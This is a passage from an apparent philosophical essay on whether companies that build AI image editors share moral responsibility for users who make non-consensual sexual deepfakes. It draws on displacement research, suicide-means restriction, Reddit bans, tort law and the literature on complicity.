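The size of the increase also suggests that much of it was new activity. MrDeepfakes had 48,734 posts over about seven years, or roughly 130 a week, while Website A alone gained 737 a week. If everyone who posted on MrDeepfakes had moved to Website A and kept posting at the old average rate, that would explain less than a fifth of the gain. The comparison is rough, because the sites may count posts differently and MrDeepfakes may have been busier towards the end. The study is therefore good evidence that the law and the closure did not reduce total activity on these forums, but it does not show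 what share of MrDeepfakes' activity moved to them.

### Committed users and casual ones

MrDeepfakes itself began as a case of displacement. In February 2018 Reddit banned a deepfakes forum with more than 90,000 subscribers, and MrDeepfakes opened within about a week. *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (Ding, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) reports that many of the forum's members moved to MrDeepfakes. Its title compares current efforts against this kind of abuse to the fairground game.

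People who post on such a site already want fakes, and many have the skill and software to make them. Closing the site removes an audience but leaves the desire, skill and software in place. *From Celebrities to Anyone* (Cui, Wu and Zhang, 2026) found 24,105 sexual fakes in 41 days on 4chan's board for adult requests. A small group of producers, one of whom made 780 of the fakes, sustained the board and relied mainly on open models. Adding a confirmation box to a commercial image editor would not affect their use of those models.

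A man who can't make fakes himself has fewer alternatives. *It Takes a Forum* (Medeiros, Kohno and colleagues, 2026) examined a long-running thread on another 4chan board, where people posted 17,702 requests for pictures between June and November 2025. By the researchers' count, only 62 got one. The true number is probably higher, because the labelling software tended to miss things and the researchers could not see private messages. Still, someone who relied on that thread would usually have been disappointed. He could instead use a commercial "nudify" app, and the study found links to 54 of them on Reddit, but he would have to want the picture enough to look for one, pay for it and trust it with his photographs.

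The earlier trials suggest that friction mostly stops people who do not want the picture much. A refusal or a closure also stops people who want it badly, and they are more likely to go elsewhere. Of the people stopped, a smaller share should therefore go elsewhere after friction than after a refusal or a closure. Nobody seems to have tested this by following users from one image editor to another.

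### Household gas and handguns

The longest record of what happens when people lose access to a means of harm comes from research on suicide. Suicide is not misuse, and people in despair are not like people who abuse others. But for decades many people argued that those determined to die would find another way, which is the same argument people make about misuse.

British household gas once contained enough carbon monoxide to kill. Suppliers gradually removed it during the 1960s and early 1970s, for reasons unrelated to their customers' mental health. *British Gas Suicide Story and Its Criminological Implications* (Clarke and Mayhew, 1988) reports that annual suicides in England and Wales fell from 5,714 in 1963 to 3,693 in 1975, while suicides rose in most other European countries. Gas accounted for about 2,290 of the deaths (40%) in 1963 and almost none by 1975.

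The total would have stayed near 5,700 if everyone had switched to another method, and would have fallen to about 3,430 if nobody had switched and nothing else had changed. It fell to 3,693, so as a rough estimate, other methods replaced about 12% of the gas deaths.

Other estimates are less favourable. *The coal gas story* (Kreitman, 1976) found that suicides by other methods rose between 1960 and 1971, markedly in some groups. *Association Between Means Restriction of Poison and Method-Specific Suicide Rates* (Lim, Buckley and colleagues, 2021), a review of 62 studies from 26 countries, includes one estimate of a 28% rise in other methods in England and Wales. A rise of that size in the 60% of suicides that did not involve gas would replace a little under half of the gas deaths.

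The results also varied by country. In Scotland, gas suicides fell by 95% between 1962 and 1975, but total suicides fell by only 10%. The rise in other methods was about three-quarters as large as the fall in gas deaths, so displacement could have been high. In the Netherlands, total suicides rose by 31%. But deaths by other methods rose by about 34 per million people while gas deaths fell by only 14 per million, so switching can't explain most of that increase. Clarke and Mayhew argue in *Crime as Opportunity* that other forms of suicide were rising in both countries for separate reasons, which hid the benefit of safer gas. This is plausible for the Netherlands but harder to establish for Scotland. Across all the poisons they reviewed, Lim and colleagues found that restrictions reduced deaths by the restricted poison without an equivalent shift to other methods.

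Handgun waiting periods are closer to friction, because the buyer still gets the gun, usually two to seven days later. *Handgun Waiting Periods Reduce Gun Deaths* (Luca, Malhotra and Poliquin, 2017) covers every change in American state waiting-period laws from 1970 to 2014. It compares changes in gun deaths in states that adopted a waiting period with changes in other states over the same years, and estimates that the laws reduced gun homicides by 17%. A narrower comparison, based on a federal law that forced 19 states to introduce a five-day wait in the 1990s, gave the same figure. Homicides without guns did not change significantly, which suggests that few would-be killers switched weapons. Gun suicides fell by 7% to 11% in the main analysis, but that result disappeared in some versions of the analysis, and some people may have turned to other methods.

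Later research casts doubt on the effect on homicide. *State Policies Regulating Firearms and Changes in Firearm Mortality* estimates that waiting periods reduce firearm homicides by only 1%, with a 95% interval from a 13% decrease to a 14% increase, which excludes the earlier figure of 17%. If waiting periods hardly reduce gun homicides, the lack of a rise in other homicides is not evidence for or against displacement. *Effect of firearms legislation on suicide and homicide in Canada*, which covers 1981 to 2016, also found signs that some groups had shifted from firearms to another method of suicide. The gas case is much stronger evidence because the fall in gas deaths is beyond dispute.

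### Banned communities on Reddit

In 2015 Reddit banned r/fatpeoplehate, a forum for ridiculing overweight people with more than 150,000 subscribers, and r/CoonTown, a racist forum. The bans resemble the closure of MrDeepfakes, but the forums' users could stay on Reddit, so researchers could follow them. In *You Can't Stay Here*, Chandrasekharan, Pavalanathan and colleagues (2017) compiled lists of hateful words typical of the two forums and compared the forums' members with similar users elsewhere on Reddit. More members than expected stopped using their accounts. Those who stayed reduced their use of the hateful words by at least 80%, and the forums they moved to did not become significantly more hateful.

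Part of that 80% is the loss of the forums where people had used the words most. Di Lizia and Shevchenko avoided this problem in *Can hate speech be banned online?* (2026) by counting only comments made outside the banned forums. They studied about 2,000 forums that Reddit closed in June 2020, and compared people who had commented in the larger ones with other users, before and after the ban. The affected users wrote about 20% fewer slurs in the rest of Reddit, even though the most active of them commented 10% more. They found no sign that anyone had recreated the forums elsewhere on the site. If displacement within Reddit had been the main effect, slurs in the remaining forums should have increased.

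Some people did leave for other sites. *Reddit Community Interventions and Cross-Platform Response* (Ahmed, 2026) examined Voat, a rival with looser rules. Voat's community for r/fatpeoplehate grew from 180 posts and comments in the 90 days before the ban to 46,750 in the 90 days from the ban onwards. But the original community was far more active. Chandrasekharan and colleagues counted 1.2 million posts and comments in r/fatpeoplehate between January and the ban on 10 June, equivalent to about 680,000 in 90 days. Activity on Voat therefore replaced about 7% of what Reddit had lost.

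The true figure may be higher, because members could have gone to other sites and Ahmed could not match accounts between Reddit and Voat. The people who move may also be the worst offenders. Ahmed cites earlier research on two other Reddit communities that moved to their own websites, where fewer people took part but some of the content became more extreme. So a ban can reduce total abuse while concentrating what remains among people who encourage one another.

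None of these cases gives a displacement rate for image editors. Many people did not use the obvious alternatives to gas, so the existence of nudify apps doesn't show that everyone an editor stops will switch to one. But a company can't assume that displacement is as low as 7% either, because members of a banned forum need one another, while a man can make a fake nude with just one other app.

### If another company would have served him

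Suppose displacement is certain in one case. If the first image editor had refused to undress the man's colleague, he would have got an identical picture from a second company a minute later. The defender can then use what philosophers call a replaceability argument:

1. A company wrongs the woman by serving the man only if this leaves her worse off than she would have been if the company had refused.
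2. If the company had refused, another would have served him, and she would have been just as badly off.
3. Therefore the company did not wrong her.

The evidence on displacement concerns only the second premise, and suggests that it is true of some users and false of many others. A company usually can't tell these users apart, so it can't use the argument to justify serving all of them.

The first premise has some appeal, because refusing to take part in something harmful seems pointless if nobody benefits. In a well-known example from 1973, the philosopher Bernard Williams imagined George, an unemployed chemist who objects to chemical weapons and is offered a job developing them. If George refuses, a more enthusiastic chemist will take the job and the weapons will arrive sooner. Williams thought this did not settle what George should do, because it also matters to George what he himself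 does.

People can be complicit in a wrong that would have happened without them. A getaway driver is still guilty even if the robbers could have called three other drivers. The first premise would also excuse users. If dozens of men make fake nudes of the same actress on the same day, each can truthfully say that she would have been about as badly off without his. Defenders of the user-only claim hold users responsible for what they do, so they have to reject the first premise when a user appeals to it.

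The defender may answer that the user intends to degrade the woman while the company only wants to sell edits. That difference may matter, but it has nothing to do with replaceability. Any excuse it gives the company would be equally strong if no other company sold such a tool.

Whether the misuse would have happened anyway still affects how much usefulness a company should give up to prevent it. If refusing every edit of a person's photograph would prevent no abuse, a company would have little reason to deprive millions of honest users of the feature. Refusing requests to undress a stranger in a photograph takes almost nothing away from those users, so even a small chance of preventing harm justifies it.

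Another objection is that every supplier could use the same excuse. Suppose ten companies offer image editors, and each correctly points out that the other nine would serve the man. If the excuse works, none of them wrongs the woman, even though she would have been safe if all ten had refused. Each company is treating the others' willingness to do wrong as permission to do it too. A company can fairly reply that it doesn't control its competitors. That explains why its refusal might not protect her, but it doesn't justify taking part.

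Open models weaken this objection, because thousands of people have already downloaded them and could keep using them even if all ten companies refused. But not everyone can run a downloaded model. Cui and colleagues note that one popular image model needs 8 gigabytes of graphics memory and a video model 24, which many people's computers lack. If the ten companies all refused, they would still stop most people who lack the equipment or the patience to run a model themselves.

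The second premise also leaves out the effect that one company can have on other suppliers. The first company to offer an undressing feature shows its rivals that customers want it and gives them a precedent to cite when critics complain. Each new supplier then makes the next one look harmless, as with the marginal risk of open weights. A very large company can also create demand by showing the feature to people who would never have searched for it. It is hard to believe that some obscure app would otherwise have made the millions of pictures that Grok made in nine days.

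Withdrawal can also matter. MrDeepfakes shut down when a provider stopped serving it, although that company could have reasoned that the site would soon find a replacement. In May 2025 Civitai, a major library of image models, removed models designed to imitate real people. Medeiros and colleagues found that mentions of such tools on 4chan rose briefly in July and August, perhaps because some sharing moved there, but they still regard Civitai's policy as evidence that a host can act effectively. This objection to the replaceability argument applies best to companies that are early or large. A small company that enters a crowded market may have no effect on its rivals, so the case against it has to rest on its own part in what the man does.

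## From influencing misuse to being responsible for it

A company can increase the misuse of its image editor without deserving blame for it. If it translates the menus into Spanish, more people will be able to use the editor and a few of them will make fake nudes, but nobody would say that the company should have kept Spanish speakers out. Evidence that design affects misuse therefore doesn't settle who is responsible. An argument for holding designers responsible needs several more premises:

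1. A design choice raised the rate of some kind of misuse.
2. The designer knew that it would, or should have known.
3. The designer could have chosen an alternative that would have lowered the rate.
4. The cost of the alternative was reasonable compared with the harm.
5. Another person's free choice to do the harm does not by itself cancel the designer's responsibility.
6. Therefore the designer bears some responsibility for the added misuse.

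The argument also relies on the moral principle that people are partly responsible for increasing a serious harm to others if they do so knowingly or carelessly and could reasonably have avoided it. Hardly anyone disputes this when a factory's smoke makes its neighbours ill. Most of the disagreement is about the fifth premise, which extends the principle to harm that happens only because somebody else decides to cause it. The Spanish menus don't meet the fourth premise, because leaving out a language would deprive many honest people of the editor to stop very few abusers.

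The conclusion applies only to the added misuse. In the earlier invented example, once we allow for displacement, a company that leaves out the friction raises the number of fake nudes from 6,400 to 8,000, so it is responsible for the extra 1,600. It may also be complicit in the other pictures its editor makes, but showing that would require a different argument, since those pictures would have existed anyway.

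### Why the argument does not need values in artefacts

None of the premises requires the editor to embody a value. Suppose a council switches off the lamps in an alley to save a little money, and robberies there double. We can blame the council without believing that the lamps embodied the value of safety, because the darkness led to more robberies, the council should have expected this, and the saving wasn't worth it.

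Pitt could therefore accept the whole argument. He already blames the people who install faulty brakes. He could say that the only values involved in a careless launch are those of managers who wanted more users and cared too little about the people in the photographs. Since he thinks values exist only in people, his view gives us a reason to look closely at those managers. Heyndels rejects the neutrality thesis but reaches a similar conclusion, because he thinks one point of talking about values in artefacts is to remind us that their creators are responsible for them.

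A defender of the user-only claim therefore can't rely on the neutrality thesis. They would have to show that one of the premises is false in order to infer "its maker is not responsible" from "the tool has no values".

### Responsibility for a rate

A woman who finds a fake nude of herself among the 8,000 can't show that the missing friction led to it. Lawyers usually test for a cause by asking whether the harm would have happened but for what the defendant did, and four in five of these pictures would have existed even with the friction. She would lose in a civil court, where she has to show that the friction would probably have protected her. If each picture shows a different woman, the other 7,999 would lose too, even though the company's choice added 1,600 pictures.

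The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation in the Law* describes a test that courts sometimes use in effect when they can't establish what would otherwise have happened. They ask whether the harm would have had the same chance of happening without the act. If a million women know someone who uses the editor, the missing friction raises their average chance of appearing in a fake from 0.64% to 0.8%. The entry notes that this is a different theory of causation, on which raising the probability of a harm can count as causing it. Critics think this is a poor account of causation. A gunman who fires at a man and misses has raised the man's chance of dying, but he didn't cause the death if someone else's bullet killed the man.

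Responsibility for a rate doesn't depend on that theory. Across the whole group, the missing friction raised the number of pictures from 6,400 to 8,000. Nobody knows which pictures are the extra ones, which matters a great deal to a court deciding whom to compensate but much less for assigning blame. If a restaurant's undercooked chicken raises the number of customers who fall ill in a week from two to twelve, the cook is responsible for ten illnesses, even if nobody can say which two people would have been ill anyway.

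The premise needs evidence about the particular design. The die-roll experiments provide that evidence for the goal dial, and the Grok figures support the premise for a combination of features and publicity. For many features, nobody has measured the effect, and we can't assume that a company raised the rate of misuse just because people misused its product.

Some philosophers would extend responsibility to contributions that make no apparent difference, such as one person's greenhouse gas emissions. *Individual contributions to collective harm* (2019) discusses Christian Barry and Gerhard Øverland's proposal that we have reason to avoid such conduct because it may become part of what actually causes the harm. This could apply to a small image editor whose effect on total misuse is too slight to detect. But the proposal goes beyond responsibility for added misuse, so the argument here doesn't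 rely on it.

### What a designer can foresee

A developer may be able to foresee a particular misuse of a general-purpose model even though nobody can list everything that people will do with it. Similarly, the owner of a swimming pool can't list every way to get hurt in one but knows that children drown in pools.

A developer can foresee misuse before release by looking at what people did with similar products and by running its own tests. Sexual fakes were an obvious risk for any photo editor released in late 2025, since people had been sharing them in large online communities for years. Other problems, such as a phrase that gets past a filter, show up only in testing. If a kind of misuse is so new that no reasonable amount of testing would have revealed it, the premise about knowledge is false and the developer isn't to blame for the harm to the first victims.

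As Heyndels argues, a designer's ignorance can be culpable. It seems culpable when the designer had reason to look into something and could have done so fairly easily. HP, for example, could have tested its face-tracking camera on people with different skin colours. Vergnolle found that X left Grok out of all three of its annual risk reports. So if X's managers were surprised by what users did with the edit button, that would be a poor excuse.

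In *Moral and Legal Responsibility for General-Purpose Technologies*, Grimmelmann and Widder find it puzzling that people try to excuse AI companies by calling their products general-purpose, since it is unclear why a technology's other uses should override its harmful ones. They identify six factors that explain when the excuse is persuasive. On the argument made here, generality could help a company either by making a misuse harder to predict or by making a safeguard more burdensome for honest users. Generality does neither when the misuse is digitally undressing a stranger in a photograph.

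Floridi has proposed a much broader principle, called distributed moral responsibility, for harm that results from many people's actions when none of the actions is good or evil in itself. According to *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (2026), the principle assigns full responsibility by default to everyone who was causally relevant to the outcome, whatever they intended, although other considerations can override the default. The paper applies the principle to developers of AI agents for hacking, which security staff use to find weaknesses in their own systems. It then considers whether those developers can reasonably foresee the consequences and have enough power to prevent them. Without these further questions, the principle would hold the manufacturer of the camera that took the colleague's photograph responsible too.

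After release, a company can learn from complaints what it failed to foresee. The New York Times estimated that Grok was making about 200,000 sexualised pictures of women a day before X restricted it. Companies need time to notice a problem and build a fix, but X could presumably have switched off the edit button while it worked on one. At that rate, each day of waiting did serious harm to the women in the pictures.

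Developers and deployers often know different things. A developer that has tested its model knows what the model can produce, while the deployer deals with the customers and receives their complaints. If the deployer doesn't pass the complaints on, the developer may have an excuse for not knowing about them, unless it never gave the deployer a way to report them. A developer that publishes its model's weights may hear nothing about how people use them, so it has to rely more on what it can learn before release.

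### Is leaving out a safeguard an act or an omission?

In January, X adopted the alternative of having Grok refuse to put real people in revealing clothing. The company could probably have built these refusals before it launched the edit button in December, since it announced them only sixteen days after the launch. For other products, engineers would have to say what was possible at the time.

How much a company should sacrifice for an alternative may depend on whether it does harm or merely allows it. Most people think it is worse to stab a beggar to death than to refuse him the five dollars he needs to survive, an example from *The Morality of Interference*. They would accept a large loss to avoid killing someone but don't feel obliged to accept the same loss to save a stranger. A company could argue that leaving out a filter merely allows other people to do wrong. If that is right, it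 would owe potential victims only precautions that require little sacrifice, and the premise about reasonable cost would often be false.

One way to draw the line is to ask who started the sequence of events that led to the harm. Woollard explains in *The Doctrine of Doing and Allowing* that the philosopher Philippa Foot distinguished between starting such a sequence and allowing it to continue. Foot counted both failing to stop the sequence and removing an obstacle that would have held it back as allowing, even though removing an obstacle takes some action.

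Suppose a company switches off a working filter to make its editor faster. Its own editor still has to make the picture a user asks for, on the company's computers and often for a fee. So the case doesn't fit well with Foot's idea of removing an obstacle and allowing users' existing plans to continue, though it might seem to. Someone who opens a floodgate removes an obstacle in this sense, because the water then flows in without their help.

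Another approach defines doing harm as interfering with the course of events and allowing harm as leaving events alone. This distinction is hard to apply to defaults. When Grok's designers decided where finished pictures would go, they had to write software that either published them or kept them private. Grok's pictures didn't already go somewhere by themselves, so neither default left things alone. X can't call publishing the pictures non-interference merely because users didn't change the setting.

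Releasing an editor without a safeguard, such as a question about consent, is an act for which we should judge the company. The company might object that every product needs some default but doesn't need extra safeguards, so leaving one out is an omission. But a carmaker that leaves out the brakes is still selling cars without brakes. Likewise, if the editor is dangerous without the safeguard, the company has still released a dangerous editor.

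American lawyers face the same question because people generally have no legal duty to stop someone else from harming a third person. In *Intervening Wrongdoing in Tort*, Goldberg and Zipursky (2009) explain that the *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, an influential summary of the law on injuries, limits this rule to people who played no part in creating the risk. Anyone whose conduct helped create it has the ordinary duty to take reasonable care. By that test, a company that releases an image editor has to take care over what its users may do with it. Goldberg and Zipursky think the test is too broad because they see wrongful action as closer to doing something to another person than to merely creating a risk.

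Even if a missing safeguard counts as an omission, the company may still be responsible. The law usually does not hold people liable for failing to prevent harm, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists an exception for those who caused the danger. Some philosophers deny that allowing a harm is a way of causing it. The encyclopedia's *Notes to Doing vs. Allowing Harm* point out that if they are right, we should doubt that people are morally responsible only for what they cause, because people may be able to prevent harms they didn't cause.

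Enabling harm may be a third category, distinct from doing and allowing it. Barry, Lindauer and Øverland note in *Doing, Allowing, and Enabling Harm* that psychologists have studied enabling as distinct from causing, while moral philosophers have normally divided conduct into doing and allowing. Enabling seems to best describe what the company does. It doesn't decide to undress the woman, but it gives the man the means, which is more than standing by. By contrast, an AI company that declines to build a detector for fakes made with other companies' models merely allows harm, and it would be unreasonable to demand as much of it in that case as in the case of its own product.

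### Does the user's free choice break the chain?

The best-developed case for clearing the designer comes from *Causation in the Law* (1959), by the legal philosophers H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré. They held that a cause must at least be necessary for the harm, given the other conditions. But every event has countless necessary conditions. A house fire needs oxygen, for example, but we don't usually say that oxygen caused it. Hart and Honoré counted only free, informed human actions and abnormal coincidences as causes, and treated the rest as background. If a free action comes between someone's earlier conduct and the harm, that conduct becomes part of the background too. On this view, the man who typed the request caused the fake nude, and the editor's design was a background condition.

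English courts have adopted much of this. *Novus Actus and Beyond* (Du Bois-Pedain, 2021) discusses *Kennedy (No 2)*, in which a man supplied heroin to another man, who injected himself and died. The House of Lords held that the supplier had not caused the death, because the user was an adult who had made his own informed decision. The man with the photograph also knows what he is doing, and nobody forces him.

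Honoré defended the rule in the previous version (2005) of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation in the Law*. He argued that without a limit like this, we would have to share our successes and failures with everyone who made them possible, and would lose part of our sense of who we are. A student's exam result would belong equally to the parents, the teacher and whoever paid the fees.

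This is a good reason to say that the result is especially the student's, but not to deny the teacher any credit. If a new teacher raises a school's pass rate from 60% to 80%, we praise her for the improvement, even though every pupil freely decided whether to study and nobody can tell which pupils would have failed without her. People who accept this can hardly object in principle to blaming a designer for raising the rate of abuse.

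The rule may still describe how people ordinarily think. Summers, in *Commonsense Causation in the Law*, argues that psychology experiments support Hart and Honoré's emphasis on choices and abnormal events. That may be why the slogan "people kill people" sounds convincing. But who shares responsibility for a harm is a separate question from what people tend to call its cause. Honoré himself noted that the law often holds people responsible for encouraging or helping others, or giving them opportunities to do harm, even when it would be unnatural to say they caused what the others did.

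According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a later person breaks the chain only if they act independently of any motive that the earlier person supplied. Design can therefore affect whether the rule applies. A company that merely makes undressing possible might be able to rely on the rule, but it would have more trouble if its feed of stripped celebrities gave the man the idea.

### Negligence and other people's crimes

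If a wrongdoer's free choice always cleared anyone who had made the wrong easier, some ordinary duties would make no sense. Weinrib discusses the English case *Stansbie v. Troman*, in which a decorator left a customer's house unlocked while he went out to buy wallpaper, and a thief came in and took her jewellery. The decorator argued that the theft broke the chain of causation between his carelessness and her loss, but the court rejected this. Leaving the door unlocked was careless because a thief might come in.

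The case also suggests that a designer should answer only for the kind of misuse that made the design careless. Honoré considered someone who wrongfully blocks a path, forcing a walker to take a more dangerous route beside a canal. If the walker slips and falls in, it seems right to blame the person who blocked the path. But if a passer-by throws the walker in, it seems natural to blame the passer-by, since thugs weren't what made the route dangerous. Similarly, a company that negligently makes it easy to undress people in photographs with its image editor doesn't thereby become responsible for a user who forges a parking permit with it.

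Goldberg and Zipursky warn against holding everyone who creates an opportunity for wrongdoing liable for the harm that results. They argue that the *Restatement* would expose a fertiliser manufacturer to claims from the victims of a terrorist's bomb, although an American appeals court dismissed such a claim in 1999. They say it would also expose a woman to a claim if she meets a date at a bar where her violent, jealous ex-boyfriend sometimes drinks and the ex-boyfriend attacks her date. They add that what moral duties people have is a separate question from who should be able to sue. Still, a moral argument that blamed the woman would be a bad one.

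The argument about designers does not imply that the woman threatened by her ex-boyfriend is to blame. She may have knowingly raised the risk by going out, and she could have stayed at home, but she shouldn't have to give up an ordinary evening out because of his threats. Whether the fertiliser manufacturer is responsible depends on facts about chemistry and farming, such as whether it could have made a less explosive product that worked as well. In both cases, responsibility depends on whether there was a reasonable alternative, whereas Hart and Honoré made it depend on the intervening choice.

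### Predictable choices and complicity

Du Bois-Pedain argues that the rule about free choices doesn't fit many court decisions either. Courts have held that a police officer's shot at a suspect who was using someone as a human shield didn't break the chain of causation, even though the officer's decision was free enough to make him liable in a civil case. She prefers the philosopher Joel Feinberg's approach, in which the more predictable someone's behaviour is, the less likely it is to break the chain, whether or not it is voluntary. It is predictable that some users of an unfiltered image editor will make fake nude images of people they know.

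Feinberg's approach doesn't always count against the designer. He also thought that when a very slight stimulus is enough to set someone off, their own character mostly explains what they do. A man who would use any editor he could find to humiliate his colleague fits that description. The company seems to bear a larger share of the responsibility when a user had never thought of making such a picture until the editor suggested it. Du Bois-Pedain adds that someone who deliberately exploits another person's weakness can't use that weakness as an excuse.

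Complicity is another reason to reject the idea that only the last person to act is responsible. Even the legal scholar Glanville Williams, who held that the last free agent replaces earlier ones as the responsible person, made an exception for accomplices. Blomberg goes further in *How to be morally responsible for another's free intentional action*, imagining a case in which Stringer wants Mouzone dead. Stringer truthfully tells Omar that Mouzone murdered the person Omar loved, expecting with a probability of 0.8 that Omar will decide to kill Mouzone and succeed. Omar freely decides to do it, and Mouzone dies.

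Blomberg compares this with a case where Stringer shoots at Mouzone himself, again with a 0.8 chance of killing him. He argues that Stringer is fully blameworthy for the killing in both cases, because each time he intended the death, foresaw how it would happen and caused it in that way. Omar is presumably fully blameworthy too. The example is powerful partly because Stringer neither lies nor threatens, so we can't say he took away Omar's freedom.

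Most designers don't intend the misuse, and Blomberg's argument is mainly about people who do. He thinks it plausible that someone who recklessly or negligently brings about another person's free wrongdoing is also blameworthy for it, but not fully. This claim is enough for the argument about designers, although he defends it in less detail than his main argument.

Blomberg considers the objection that free people are less predictable than guns. Omar might see a police car outside Mouzone's house and change his mind. Blomberg replies that what matters is whether Stringer could foresee the result. An AI company is often better placed than Stringer to do this. It may have no idea what a particular user will do, but with a million users and some earlier data it can estimate how many will misuse a feature, much as an insurer can estimate next year's crashes without knowing which drivers will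 have them.

### Knife sellers and locksmiths

The premises are easier to test on simple cases. Suppose a shopkeeper sells a kitchen knife to a stranger, who stabs his neighbour with it. The shopkeeper knew that people sometimes do this, but she had no reason to suspect him. Her sales also hardly affect the number of stabbings, since nearly every home already has a knife, so she isn't responsible for this one. An AI developer is in much the same position when its chatbot corrects the grammar of an ordinary email that someone later uses in a fraud.

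Now suppose another customer had heard the man say he was going to stab his neighbour, and had warned the shopkeeper before she sold him the knife. She would be partly responsible for the stabbing, even if he had another knife at home, because she knew what he planned to do and refusing would have cost her only one sale. Requests to an image editor often contain this kind of warning, as when a man asks it to undress the woman in a photograph. Even if none of the deployer's staff read the request, the deployer chose to let the software carry out requests without checking them. A developer that has published a model's weights gets no such warning about a particular user.

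A locksmith who teaches an evening class may know that some of his students will misuse what they learn, but not which ones. Suppose he teaches 300 students a year and one in 300 becomes a burglar. He can expect to train one burglar a year, but the other students have good reasons to learn, so this alone doesn't make him blameworthy. If checking students' identities would deter half of the would-be burglars and hardly bother honest students, but he doesn't check, then he is partly responsible for the extra burglar he trains every two years. Developers of general-purpose models are usually in his position. They can be nearly certain that some people will misuse the model, so their responsibility depends largely on what they could reasonably have done about it.

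Suppose the locksmith teaches the same lessons but advertises them with "Get into anyone's flat without their knowing". He will attract more burglars and may give a few other people the idea of burglary. He also shows that he is happy to take burglars' money. This makes him more responsible than before. An AI deployer can do the same by advertising an ordinary image model as a way to undress people in photos. The model's developer may be blameless at first. But if it sees the advertisements and keeps supplying the deployer through its API, it is also to blame, like the shopkeeper who ignored the warning.

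In the last version, the locksmith advertises honestly and has no reason to suspect his students. Then a detective tells him that two of them used a method from his fourth lesson to burgle flats. He could replace the lesson easily, but he keeps teaching it until the summer because rewriting it is a nuisance. He wasn't to blame for the first burglaries, but he is partly responsible if students who learn the method after the warning use it to break in.

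The locksmith can't make his former students forget the lesson. Similarly, a developer can't take back model weights it has published, though it can still warn the websites that host the model. A company that runs its own image editor has less excuse for leaving a known problem unfixed, because a new filter applies to every user at once.

Prosecutors have to consider some of the same differences. *Criminal Liability of Generative Artificial Intelligence Providers* (Mojica-Hanke, Goger and colleagues, 2026) examines how German criminal law applies when a user deliberately makes sexual abuse images of children with an AI model. It compares cases that differ in the model's purpose, how its developer published it, the quality of its moderation and whether users could share the results through the product. It concludes that the user is generally the main offender, but that the people responsible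 for the model may also be liable for supporting the offence, depending on such factors.

Such liability depends mainly on intent. In Germany this includes conditional intent, which roughly means accepting a crime as a real possibility and going ahead anyway. Companies can't commit crimes under German law, so the risk falls on whoever is legally responsible for the company, not on the developers it employs. Carelessness is a crime only where a statute makes it one. The moral argument covers more people, because a designer who should have known about the misuse but never looked into it can satisfy every premise without having accepted that anyone would commit a crime.

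## Does the designer's responsibility reduce the user's?

People who object to blaming AI companies for misuse often say that it "shifts" responsibility away from the user. The word suggests that there is a fixed amount of blame to divide. On this fixed-sum view, if the company deserves 30% of the blame for a fake nude, the man who requested it can deserve at most 70%. On an additive view, we judge each party by what they did, knew and could control, and the amounts of blame need not add up to a particular total. The man could deserve as much blame as if he had acted alone, and the company could deserve some too.

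### Why blame is not a fixed sum

Compensation often works like a fixed sum, because the victim's loss sets the total. If a woman's losses come to £20,000 and the man and the company both owe her damages, every pound the company pays reduces what he owes by a pound. Blame has no fixed total. If it did, ten men who planned and made a fake together would each bear a tenth of the blame, and a man could make himself less guilty by recruiting his friends.

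Suppose the woman learns who made the picture and, a month later, that the company had ignored hundreds of complaints about its editor. She now has good reason to be angry with the company. But she has learned nothing new about what the man knew or wanted, so she has no reason to think better of him. Some philosophers call the mistake of thinking otherwise the "pie fallacy".

People who seem less responsible because someone else was involved may simply have contributed less to the harm. If two strangers each slip half a lethal dose of poison into a man's tea, each is arguably less responsible for his death than a poisoner who used a full dose, because each contributed less poison. The same would be true of a stranger who added half a dose if the other half had come from a kettle contaminated by accident, with nobody else to blame.

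The same test works for the image editor. Suppose the company switched off a filter to save money, and the man made his picture the next day. Now suppose a bug nobody could have foreseen disabled the filter. The company is blameless in the second case, but the man did the same thing for the same reasons, so he is equally to blame in both. The company's guilt therefore doesn't reduce his. A design can still affect how much blame a user deserves, but only by changing something about the user, such as what he knew or how well he could control himself.

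### Deliberate, impulsive and misled users

The view that the designer's responsibility adds to the user's, rather than reducing it, fits deliberate abuse best. A man who has resented his colleague for months, clicks through a warning and sends the generated picture to the whole office knows what he is doing and has plenty of time to stop. If the company should have refused his request, it is also to blame, but he still has no excuse.

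Impulsive abuse is harder to judge. Suppose the man had no such plan but saw an edit button under her photograph late one night and used it. Isserow (2024), in *Situational Dependence and Blame's Arrow*, argues that circumstances can excuse people to varying degrees. In one of her examples, Jill is celebrating a promotion when a colleague says she got it only because the boss finds her sexy. He often makes such remarks, and this time she throws her shoe at his head. Jill has a partial excuse because she fully intended to keep her temper and her rage made that extremely difficult. Isserow distinguishes this loss of control from simply giving in to temptation.

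The man with the edit button is usually like someone who gives in to temptation. He saw an opportunity and took it, and the button didn't stop him from acting on any better intention he had. He may deserve less blame than the man who planned his abuse for months, because a moment's spite is less malicious than a long campaign. But that difference comes from the men's motives, and it would remain even if the button's designers had done nothing wrong.

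In the die-roll experiments, most people cheated when they only had to turn a dial towards profit. But the share of people who do something is a poor measure of how hard it is to avoid, and leaving the dial at the honest end took no more effort than moving it and cost very little. So the high rate of cheating doesn't establish a stronger excuse, though it may seem unfair to blame someone for doing what almost everybody does in the same position. The result suggests that someone who cheated with the dial was no worse than most people, but most people may have been slightly to blame.

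Outsiders may also underestimate how much a design matters. Isserow reviews evidence that people explain others' bad behaviour by their character and their own by the situation. In a 2021 study, people who imagined having a car accident were more likely to blame the situation if the driving conditions were bad. When they imagined somebody else having the accident, they tended to blame the driver whatever the conditions. Isserow notes that a large review found only limited support for a general bias, but better support for one concerning bad behaviour. Such a bias could make the user-only claim seem more convincing than it is, because a reader who hears about a fake nude would focus on the man and overlook the button. Correcting the bias means examining the role of the button's designers more closely, but doesn't by itself excuse the man.

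Users whom a company misled often have an excuse. Suppose an app offers a library of "AI-generated models" who are really women photographed without their knowledge, and a user makes sexual pictures of them. If he had no reason to doubt the label, he is hardly to blame for wronging them. According to Isserow, philosophers generally agree that ignorance of ordinary facts can excuse, but they disagree about ignorance of right and wrong. So a user has a much weaker excuse if he knew the woman was real but assumed that making a nude picture of her was acceptable because the app had a preset for it.

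Ignorance is no excuse when it is the user's own fault. In Isserow's example, Linda puts on lipstick while driving and hits a child she didn't see in the road. A user who skips a clear notice that his pictures will be public is in a similar position. A company can also mislead someone about only part of what he is doing. If a man makes a fake nude of a woman for himself and the image editor posts it publicly without warning, he is fully to blame for making it but less to blame for her family seeing it.

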